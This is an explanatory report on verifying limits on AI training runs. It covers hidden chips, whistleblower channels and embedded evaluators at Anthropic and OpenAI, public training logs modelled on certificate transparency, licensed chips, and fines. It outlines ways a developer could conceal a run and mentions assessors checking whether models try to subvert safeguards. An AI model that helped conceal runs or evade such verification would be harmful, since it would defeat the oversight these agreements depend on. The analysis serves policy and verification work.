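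Tracking therefore has to begin with a thorough search for existing chips, and a state that saw an agreement coming could start hiding them beforehand. According to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before an agreement and that the United States enforces its controls competently. Applied to the 20.2 million leading chips counted in 2026, that range would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 chips. Even 20,000 chips is twice what a 30-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs. The verifier would have to find the hidden chips through old sales records, physical searches or people who knew where they were.

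## Using whistleblowers, interviews and resident auditors

Some people will know about an undeclared run even if it is missing from every log and takes place in a building unknown to the verifier. Someone has to write the training code, assign the chips, replace the faulty ones and pay for the electricity. The verifier can give these people a safe way to report a run, question them directly, or place its own staff inside the developer. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could start using these methods at short notice because they need no new hardware, but say it is unclear how reliable the methods are.

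### Who would know

Published credits give a rough idea of how many people work on a large model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists probably leave out many data-centre workers and suppliers' staff. But they also include people who tested a model or prepared it for release, so a secret run could need far fewer people.

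Who would know depends on the kind of omission. This table adapts one by Baker and colleagues:

| Omission | People likely to know |
|---|---|
| Shadow run or unlogged continued pretraining | Researchers and engineers on the run; anyone who altered a declared job to hide it; cluster managers |
| Job declared as something else | Researchers and engineers who worked on the job |
| Off-book cluster | Researchers and engineers on the run; construction, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips and power; finance, procurement and legal staff |

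In every case, the managers or officials who ordered the violation would know too, as would anyone who helped to deceive the verifier's instruments.

Staff are also more likely to notice a larger run. If the hypothetical developer completed a 10^26 FLOP run in a month, almost every other research team would have to stop work. But a 10^25 FLOP run spread over a year would need only about 800 chips, and a small team could probably tell colleagues it was a routine experiment.

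### A channel the employer cannot block

An ordinary hotline is not enough if the developer, or a government behind it, is willing to spy on its staff. Even if messages to the verifier are encrypted, a camera behind the employee or hidden software on their computer could capture what they write. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that staff talk to the verifier in person, in an office that the verifier has secured. The developer would have to send relevant employees there regularly, whether or not they had anything to report. If every visit lasted equally long, the developer could not tell from the visits who had reported something.

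The developer might send only its most loyal staff to interviews, or send impostors. To guard against this, the verifier can check their names against publications and social media, test whether they know what their jobs require, and ask whether each team is a normal size for its work. The verifier would have to be selective about whom it interviews at the largest suppliers, since Amazon's cloud business and the chip maker TSMC each have around 100,000 employees.

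Both sides would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose and what the verifier may ask. Employees could describe a suspected violation and say where to find evidence, but they could not hand over models, data or code. If the verifier asked for more than was agreed, employees could tell the developer.

Some employees will know a fact that contradicts a declaration without realising that anyone has broken a rule. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. The developer would load its training code and its record of how it divided computing among projects onto a secure computer. An employee would read the relevant part while a representative of each side supervised without seeing the screen. The verifier would take away only a hash, to confirm that the employee had read the same declaration the developer had submitted.

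Whistleblowers and staff interviews could reveal omissions that compute accounting can't. For example, if the developer declared a training run as customer inference, an engineer who ran the servers and knew they had never handled customer traffic would see that the entry was false.

The verifier could offer whistleblowers money to encourage more of them to come forward, and could discourage false allegations by paying only for reports it confirms independently. Scher suggests offering asylum to people who report on their own government, and to their families.

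### Interviews and signed statements

Interviews can help a verifier even when the people interviewed want to hide something. For example, two engineers might give different accounts of what a cluster was doing in March. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that an AI researcher's own country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from a bullying inspector, but it would make it harder for the researcher to admit anything their government wanted to hide.

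Lie detectors are unlikely to establish whether undeclared training runs took place. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their personnel, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify further investigation. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because they could be abused.

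Scher also proposes that several employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, regularly sign statements that no prohibited research is under way or planned. A verifier looking for undeclared runs could ask each person to confirm only what they can see. The head of procurement would confirm the list of chip purchases, and the head of the cluster team would confirm the list of large jobs. To hide a run, the developer would then need several people to sign statements they knew were false.

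### How often insiders expose concealment

Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of how often insiders speak up, because fraud, like an undeclared training run, involves false records that several people know about. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

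Rewards seem to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers, and this applies to much of health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. This was not an experiment, and fraud may be easier for staff to notice in health care for other reasons. In 82% of the cases where the whistleblower was a named employee, they reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed.

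These figures include only frauds that came to light. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three researchers, estimates that only about a third of frauds normally do, by any route. The estimate comes from comparing former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with other companies. When the firm collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and faced unusually close scrutiny, which should have exposed most of their existing frauds.

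The SEC now runs its own reward programme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects. Scher reports that the programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. These payouts show that large rewards are workable, but not how many of the cases would have come to light without them. The SEC can fund rewards from penalties, whereas a treaty body with no power to impose fines would need a separate fund.

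The detection rate could be lower for undeclared training than for fraud. Fraud often continues for years, which gives employees time to notice it and decide what to do, but a 30-day training run might end before anyone had spoken to a lawyer.

### Legal protection

In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, and they may go to the authorities without telling their employer first. The Commission's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports online. But the directive offers no rewards, and it protects only people who report breaches of the law, so it might not cover someone who revealed a large research run that the AI Act did not require the developer to report.

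California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has a similar gap, because it doesn't require developers to list their training runs. Its whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Most cluster engineers, accountants and procurement staff would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking.

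The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law or serious dangers to public safety or national security. Employers could not use a contract to make staff give up these rights. The bill offers compensation for retaliation but no reward for reporting.

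Staff may still be afraid to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues now feared that someone would search their personal phones. Before asking anyone to speak, a verifier would want written rules on which conversations are allowed.

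### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Resident auditors can look for problems without waiting for a tip. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests a similar arrangement for AI developers.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes "access comparable to an employee's", which would let evaluators speak directly to staff and check that the company was keeping its safety commitments. Unlike nuclear inspectors, these evaluators negotiate the terms of their work with the company they examine. In early October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people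 quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic's first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, already had a joint business group with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic then gave much broader access to METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed OpenAI's monitoring. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't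 veto METR's findings. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR.

People with that much access might well hear about a large run that Anthropic had not disclosed. But METR's role is to assess the company's risks, incidents and practices, and the published terms do not require it to match every job against a list of chips. METR also has no access to model architecture, and a verifier may need some architectural details to calculate how many operations a run required.

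OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves METR and three other AI research organisations, and each has a specific task:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards | Selected models; six people for four months |
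| Transluce | OpenAI's tests of model alignment after training | A handful of models; six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and that it may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests for more access OpenAI declined. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

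OpenAI's rules on talking to staff would be a particular problem for a verifier. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Head Topics' copy of an NPR report, if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

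These assessments could reveal a lot about the models they cover, but they are not designed to find undeclared runs. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run because OpenAI told METR about it. To check whether the declarations were complete, a resident auditor would need access to every scheduler and chip inventory, and permission to speak privately to any employee.

It would also need enough people. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

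### Compartments, loyalty and automation

A developer can reduce the risk of exposure by telling fewer people. If *n* people know about a run and each has an independent probability *q* of reporting it, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose each person who knows about an undeclared training run has a 1% chance of reporting it (an invented figure). If 287 people know, the number of named contributors to GPT-4, the chance of at least one report is 94%. If only 20 know, it falls to 18%. A reward that raised each person's chance of reporting to 3% would raise the chance for the group of 20 to 46%. These figures may be too high, because people who share the same loyalties or fears don't decide independently.

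Dividing up the work can hide a project's purpose from most of the people working on it, even when there are very many of them. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people during the Second World War, and most did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. Checking declarations with staff partly solves this problem, because a technician can say that a server was busy in March without knowing what it was for.

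Hiding a run from technical checks may also require more people. A developer would probably need specialists in hardware security to tamper with secure chips. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had only 100 to 200 researchers in that field, including graduate students, and that the leading groups knew each other. The verifier could try to give most of these researchers a chance to report. However, Baker and colleagues accept that a small, carefully vetted and closely watched group might keep a violation secret.

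Loyalty is a bigger obstacle when a government orders the run, because staff may see secrecy as a patriotic duty. Scher proposes that national leaders publicly declare secret AI development a serious offence, even for people acting on a superior's orders. He cites a 1973 order in which the CIA director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A leader who had secretly approved the run could still make the declaration, but staff would then have a reason to doubt that their orders were legitimate.

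Automation could shrink the group further by replacing the engineers. In November 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's research after interviewing staff and seeing internal data. The review concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That could change within a few years. Scher warns that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, although monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections.

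Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A developer could remove that training or skip it, but the people responsible would then know about the violation and could report it themselves. People would probably still run the company and build and maintain its data centres. As AI takes over more of the research, the verifier will have to rely less on researchers and more on the people who buy, install and repair the chips, many of whom work for other companies.

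## Requiring public logs on the model of certificate transparency

A verifier can't tell from a developer's log alone whether any training runs are missing. Browser makers largely solved a similar problem with the certificates that identify websites by having browsers reject certificates that weren't publicly logged. A verifier could try the same approach with training runs, but only if someone outside the developer can refuse unlogged runs.

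When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that web address. A company called a certificate authority signs it after checking that the applicant controls the address. Browsers come with a list of authorities they accept, and in general any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any address. For years, an authority could issue a certificate for a bank or an email service without anyone else knowing.

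### DigiNotar's missing records

In June 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and on 10 July began issuing false certificates. DigiNotar found 128 of them in a routine check on 19 July and more over the next ten days. It cancelled those it found and believed it had contained the breach.

It had missed at least one, a false certificate for Google's websites. In August someone used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, according to Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) in *Black Tulip*, the final report of the Dutch security firm Fox-IT. The attack became public after Chrome warned a user in Iran about the certificate.

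DigiNotar had no record of that certificate. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, concluded that nobody could know how many other certificates the intruder had issued without a record. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but did not claim that the list was complete. The intruder had tampered with the logs, most of which were on the same servers as the certificate software. Hoogstraaten and colleagues pointed out that a lack of suspicious entries in those logs could not show that nothing unauthorised had happened.

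The investigators found a way to deal with certificates they couldn't list. Browsers could ask DigiNotar's server whether a certificate was still valid, and the server normally answered "good" unless DigiNotar had cancelled the certificate, even if it had no record of it. On 1 September the investigators changed the answer for unrecorded certificates to "revoked", so any browser that checked would reject them.

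The change came too late for DigiNotar. *Operation Black Tulip*, a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, recounts that the company went bankrupt. The web later adopted a larger version of the same solution.

### Certificate transparency step by step

Certificate transparency is a system of public logs run by several independent organisations. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set out a revised version of the protocol. The web still mainly uses the first version, but the basic steps are the same:

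1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a log a signed preview of it, called a precertificate.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time.
3. The log adds the entry to a Merkle tree, a structure that combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash called the root. The log then signs the root.
4. The website presents its certificate to browsers together with timestamps from the logs, usually at least two.
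5. The browser checks the timestamps and refuses to connect if there aren't enough.
6. Monitors download the new entries and look for certificates that shouldn't exist. A monitor can be the owner of a website, a company it pays, or anyone else who is interested.

The authority is responsible for a precertificate even if it never issues the certificate, so it can't excuse a bad entry by saying it decided not to go ahead.

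### A worked Merkle proof

The Merkle tree lets someone check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. This example uses a toy hash that combines two numbers *x* and *y* into the last two digits of 3*x* + 7*y*. Suppose the log has four entries, with hashes 12, 45, 80 and 31.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine entries 1 and 2 | 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351 | 51 |
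| Combine entries 3 and 4 | 3 × 80 + 7 × 31 = 457 | 57 |
| Combine the two results | 3 × 51 + 7 × 57 = 552 | 52 (the root) |

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies an *inclusion proof* made up of two numbers: 31, the hash of entry 4, and 51, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The person checking it hashes entry 3 to get 80, combines 80 with 31 to get 57, and combines 51 with 57 to get 52, which matches the signed root. If someone had altered entry 3 so that its hash was 81, the same steps would give 73 instead of 52.

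Unlike a real hash, the toy hash would make it easy to invent a false entry that fits. The proofs also stay short as the log grows. An inclusion proof takes three hashes in a log with eight entries and about 20 in a log with a million.

A *consistency proof* shows that the log has changed only by gaining entries. Suppose four more entries arrive and their combined hash is 29. The new root is 59, the last two digits of 3 × 52 + 7 × 29 = 359. Anyone who kept the old root, 52, needs only the number 29 to confirm that the new log contains the original four entries unchanged.

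A dishonest operator could still show different people different versions of the log, each with valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem to other work and treat each log as a trusted third party. People can detect the deception by comparing the roots they have received.

### Browsers make the log complete

Neither kind of proof applies to a certificate that nobody submitted. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* points out that authorities have no technical need to submit certificates. They submit them because browsers reject certificates without timestamps, and few website owners would pay for a certificate that most of their visitors' browsers reject.

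Browsers introduced this rule gradually. Chrome began with certificates issued after 1 January 2015 under *extended validation*, which requires stricter checks on the applicant. It now applies the rule to all certificates that publicly trusted authorities issued after 30 April 2018 (Google, *Certificate Transparency*). Chrome's market share was so large that this effectively made logging compulsory for public websites. Apple followed in October 2018. Firefox adopted the rule for desktop computers in February 2025 (Keeler, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, 2025) and later extended it to Android (Mozilla, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4*, 2026).

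Unlogged certificates can still exist, but the rule makes them useless for deceiving these browsers, so nobody has to prove that there are none. The rule doesn't apply to private authorities that a company sets up for its own computers. Google's *Certificate Transparency* guidance also lets companies exempt internal websites if only their own members trust the certificates.

Keeler explains that Firefox checks the signed timestamps but not the Merkle proofs, so when it connects it relies on the log operators' promises to add the certificates. In the discussion below that announcement, a software developer named Pierre Barre describes a log that adds the certificate before returning the timestamp, so no promise is needed. Other logs don't work this way partly because it is slower. The delay would matter much less for training, because a developer about to start a month-long run can wait a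 few minutes for the run to be logged.

Chrome is testing a design that goes further, called *Merkle Tree Certificates*. A website's evidence of its identity includes proof that its certificate is in a public tree, so an authority can't issue a valid certificate without logging it (Google, 2026). For now, ordinary certificates back up the test connections, and SecurityWeek reports that the next phase should begin in early 2027.

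### Symantec's test certificates

In September 2015, Google used the logs to find an extended validation precertificate for google.com that it had never requested. It came from Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, then a leading security company. According to the digital rights group EFF, this was the first time certificate transparency had exposed a false certificate. SecurityWeek notes that Chrome already required logging for this type of certificate.

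Symantec reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the organisations named in them. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, says Google found more after searching the public logs for a few minutes. Symantec searched again and found another 164 certificates for real web addresses and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered, which brought the total to 2,645.

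A verifier should expect similar mistakes even from honest AI developers. Symantec had its own records and good reason to check them carefully after Google complained, but its first count was too low by a factor of more than 100. The public logs could not have supplied the full count either, because Chrome required logging for only one type of certificate. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

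A log entry can show that a certificate exists, but the checks behind it need separate evidence, and so does a logged training run. Logging did not settle whether Symantec had checked its applicants properly, for example. In 2017 Google engineers said that the company had wrongly issued at least 30,000 certificates, and proposed that Chrome gradually stop accepting its existing ones. Symantec strongly objected, according to CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* (2017).

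### Twelve certificates that Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued. Fina said it had issued them for internal testing and destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them, but it could not confirm Fina's account.

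Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to notice the unauthorized certificates, because it operates logs itself and sells a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons why it missed them. Its alerts didn't work for certificates issued to numerical addresses, it had too many legitimate certificates to review by hand, and it had left alerts off for some of its addresses because they produced so much noise. After a stranger posted about the certificates online, Cloudflare also misjudged two direct reports before its staff saw a third on a public mailing list.

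Detection also depended on luck, because the certificates wouldn't have appeared in the logs if Fina hadn't submitted them. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software didn't accept Fina's certificates by default, so their logging rules gave Fina little reason to submit them. Microsoft's software did accept them, and most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't require logging.

A public log needs monitors who read it and can recognise a bad entry. A website's owner can do this for a certificate log because it knows which certificates it requested. With training, only the developer knows which runs it started, and it is the organisation under suspicion. An outside monitor would need other evidence, such as chip counts, power readings or cloud bills, and would look for a log entry matching each large job in that evidence.

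Noise should be less of a problem. The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips could complete at most about 126 runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year, so one person could read every log entry.

### What a training log would contain

A log entry for a month-long run by the hypothetical developer might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Run 41 | Find the run's jobs in the scheduler's records |
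| Commitment to code, settings and data | A hash | Check later that the developer followed the plan |
| Starting weights | "New model", or the hash of an earlier checkpoint | Connect further training to the model it builds on |
| Planned compute | 10^25 FLOP | Compare with the chip-hours used |
| Dates | 1 to 30 March | Decide when to inspect |
| Cluster | 9,600 chips at a named site | Decide which chips to inspect |

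The commitment should be a hash of the plan combined with a secret random number. Without that number, a rival could guess at parts of the plan, hash each guess and see whether it matched. If a developer adjusted its data or extended a run that was going well, it would file the change as a new entry, and the original would stay in the log. A developer can't list all the data for a reinforcement learning run in advance, so the commitment for such a run would have to cover the code, the tasks and the starting model.

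Certificates are public anyway, but a training schedule is valuable commercial information. The developer could publish only a hash of each entry and show the contents to the verifier. The public could then count the entries and detect deletions, but couldn't compare planned compute with what they knew about the developer's chips, so the verifier would have to do almost all the monitoring.

### Who could refuse an unlogged run

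Browsers have power over certificate authorities because websites need visitors. The refusing party has similar power over a developer only if it controls something the developer needs.

| Refusing party | What it could withhold | What its refusal would not affect |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Rented chips | Training on the developer's own chips |
| AI chip | Computation | Training on chips without the feature |
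| Model host, such as a download site | Distribution | Models the developer keeps or distributes itself |
| Customer | Payment | Models the developer doesn't sell |
| Regulator | Permission to sell | Models the developer doesn't offer in that market |

Cloud providers and chips could block a training run before it started. The others would normally learn about a model only when its developer released it or offered it for sale.

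Registration at release is much easier to introduce and requires no changes to chips. A host could ask for an inclusion proof when someone uploads a model, much as a browser does when it connects to a site. But final runs of released models account for only a small part of a developer's research computing, and a registry that accepted entries only at release could leave out most of the rest. A developer could also train five models and register only the one it releases.

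Registering a run before it starts would cover models that are later abandoned and give the verifier time to inspect the chips during training. It would also commit the developer to a description of the run before anyone knew the result. The log's timestamp would show only that the entry existed by a certain date, so the verifier would still need records of the chips' activity to check that training hadn't already begun.

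The draft treaty's approval rule for runs above 10^22 FLOP is a form of advance registration in which a government can refuse a run. Under Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proof design, developers would publish hashes before a run. Log entries could usefully include these hashes, but publishing them for one run doesn't oblige anyone to publish them for the next.

### Logs for software and AI models

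Software developers already use logs in similar ways. Sigstore, an open-source project, keeps a public log of software signatures. The Go programming language has a public log of package hashes, and by default Go's tools reject a public package whose hash doesn't match the log. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that extends this kind of signing to AI models. It lets users confirm who signed a model's files and that nobody has altered them since, but a valid signature doesn't show how much training went into the model or what else the signer trained.

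A proposed internet standard called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust is more general. A supplier signs a statement about a product and sends it to a log, which returns a receipt that buyers can demand. The statement could describe a training run. As with certificates, the log would be complete only for products whose buyers demanded a receipt.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for the user's Apple device, has the strictest refusal rule of these systems. Apple publishes hashes of the server software in an append-only log, and the device encrypts each request so that only servers running logged software can read it.

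The device's refusal works because the server needs something from the device to do its job. A pretraining run needs nothing from customers. The developer already has the data, and if it also owns the chips, it can finish the run without dealing with any outsider who might ask for a log entry. Apple's log also lists software versions, not the jobs they run, so even a perfect copy of the system would not give the verifier a list of training runs.

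### Models that never leave the developer

Suppose the hypothetical developer trains a model on its own chips and uses it only to help its own researchers. A regulator that controls access to the market would have no access to refuse, because no host distributes the model and no customer buys it. Browsers can safely exempt internal websites from logging because an internal certificate can't deceive the public, but an internal model that speeds up AI research could be what an agreement was meant to limit.

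The developer could itself refuse to run unlogged work, as OpenAI does with Control Room, but the managers in charge of this check could be the ones hiding a training run. For internal models, whoever refuses unlogged work has to control the computing.

### Cloud companies as the refusing party

Cloud companies could start soonest, because they already decide who may use their chips. Each would require a developer to show it a log entry before providing more than a set number of chip-hours for a run. This would cover much of the computing done by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their hardware.

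It would do little about the hypothetical developer if, say, the developer rented 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, because the 90,000 it owned could complete a 10^25 run in just over three days without involving a cloud company. A related problem is that Google's cloud business and its AI developers belong to the same parent company.

Cloud companies would also need to share information. If a developer divided a 10^25 run equally among three of them, each would see about 2.3 million chip-hours, below the verifier's margin of 3.5 million. The log could solve this if every company reported chip-hours under the same run identifier and the verifier added them up. But a customer that reserves thousands of chips often runs its own scheduler on them, so the cloud company may know how many chips are busy but not which run they are working on, and it would need the right to check.

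Cloud companies also have less commercial incentive to enforce logging than browser makers had. Website owners couldn't persuade their visitors to give up Chrome, but a developer whose cloud company refused an unlogged training run could move to a competitor. A strict cloud company might lose billions of dollars, and some cloud companies own shares in the developers they serve. The law would probably have to require all of them to refuse unlogged runs.

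### Chips that need a licence

Chips could enforce the rule on a developer's own clusters. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips with cryptographic mechanisms that stop them from working without a licence. A verifier could issue licences only for logged runs. For the run in the example entry, each of the 9,600 chips would need a licence for 720 hours of work, after which it would stop until it received another.

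Requiring an entry for every job would be impractical, since clusters like Meta's run millions of jobs a year. A better rule would require entries based on the number of chips working together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted connections between chips could limit the size of a group. For example, up to 64 of the hypothetical chips, too few to complete a 10^25 run in a year, could work together freely, but larger groups would need a log entry. The verifier would still have to watch for runs spread across many small groups and for large jobs with false entries.

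Scher and Thiergart describe a way to add such controls to existing chips. A secure processor beside each chip would determine which other chips it could connect to, and a protective case could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

O'Gara and colleagues write that mechanisms of this kind would have to withstand physical attacks, possibly by governments, and work across many chip designs and network layouts. The mechanisms would also have to protect the owner's secrets and avoid becoming tools for surveillance. Owners might accept the burden if they got something in return. For example, a government that could confirm where chips were and what they were running might allow exports it would otherwise ban.

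Almost every chip would need a mechanism that blocks unlogged work. If 99,000 of the hypothetical developer's chips had it and 1,000 older ones did not, the older chips could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 289 days. The verifier would need a registry of every chip and regular inspections to confirm that the mechanism still worked. Chips in an undeclared cluster might never have had the mechanism.

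If a government's own agency issued the licences, the government could hide a run by having the agency license it and leave it out of the log. The chips could be designed to require an inclusion proof as well, but the agency might then supply one from a separate version of the log. Two rival states could each run a log and require their chips to obtain approval from both states. Neither state could then license a secret run on those chips by itself, but either could stop the other's training by withholding approval, and few governments would willingly give a rival that power.

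## Relying on penalties where technical proof is missing

None of the checks on chips, electricity, buildings or staff can rule out every undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP, and outsiders can't yet block an unlogged run on hardware the developer owns. A rule can still work if the developer expects to lose more by hiding a run than it could gain. Tax authorities, for example, audit only a small share of returns and count on the threat of a fine to keep most other taxpayers honest.

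### When hiding a run doesn't pay

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in 1968. In the reprinted version, *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), he assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to do better by it than by spending the same time and money on something else. For a developer, let *G* be the gain from hiding a run, *F* the penalty, and *p* the probability that the verifier catches and punishes it. If the developer keeps the gain even when caught, hiding doesn't pay when:

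p × F > G

If the developer loses the gain when caught, it benefits only when it escapes, so hiding doesn't pay when:

p × F > (1 − p) × G

Suppose the hypothetical developer has a yearly turnover of €50 billion and faces a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, as under the EU's AI Act. *F* is then €1.5 billion, and the verifier needs these chances of catching and punishing a hidden run:

| Gain from hiding | Needed if the developer keeps the gain | Needed if it loses the gain |
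|---|---|---|
| €100 million | 7% | 6% |
| €500 million | 33% | 25% |
| €1 billion | 67% | 40% |
| €2 billion | Impossible | 57% |
| €5 billion | Impossible | 77% |

*G* is only the extra gain from hiding the run. If a law allows the run as long as it is declared, the developer could do it openly, so hiding it gains only secrecy and perhaps some time without a regulator's questions. If a treaty bans the run, *G* is the whole value of the model. The same fine could therefore be large enough for a reporting rule and far too small for a ban. Any drawback of hiding the run, such as a disguise that slows training, also reduces *G*.

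The probability *p* has to cover every step from first suspicion to payment of the fine. If the verifier would notice 60% of hidden runs but could prove its case and collect the full fine in only half of those, *p* would be 30%. The fine would then deter a developer from hiding a run worth up to €450 million, assuming the developer could keep the gain even if fined.

### What the laws can fine

The EU can impose by far the largest fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the maximum for providers of general-purpose models that break the rules intentionally or negligently. The American figures come from Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* for California, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) and *Section 1428* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California's law took effect on 1 January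 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

| Law | Failures it penalises | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breaking the Act's rules, including those on notification and documentation; withholding requested information or giving incomplete or misleading answers; refusing access to a model for evaluation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 (fines) |
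| California | Missing or inadequate documents; false statements about catastrophic risk; unreported incidents; breaking the company's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Similar failures | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Similar failures, or having no independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
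| New York and Illinois | Failing to file a disclosure statement or correct false information in it | $1,000 a day | 1 January 2027 |

The state penalties are tiny compared with the cost of training. At $2 per chip-hour, the hypothetical fleet costs $200,000 an hour to run, so a $1 million penalty equals five hours of chip time. A developer that failed to file a disclosure statement for a year would owe $365,000, which is less than two hours of chip time. The chip time alone for a 10^25 run costs $10 million to $21 million, so even if detection were certain, the penalties would do little to deter a developer that expected the run to be worth more than it cost. New York's original caps were $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki, but amendments in 2026 cut them to a tenth of those amounts.

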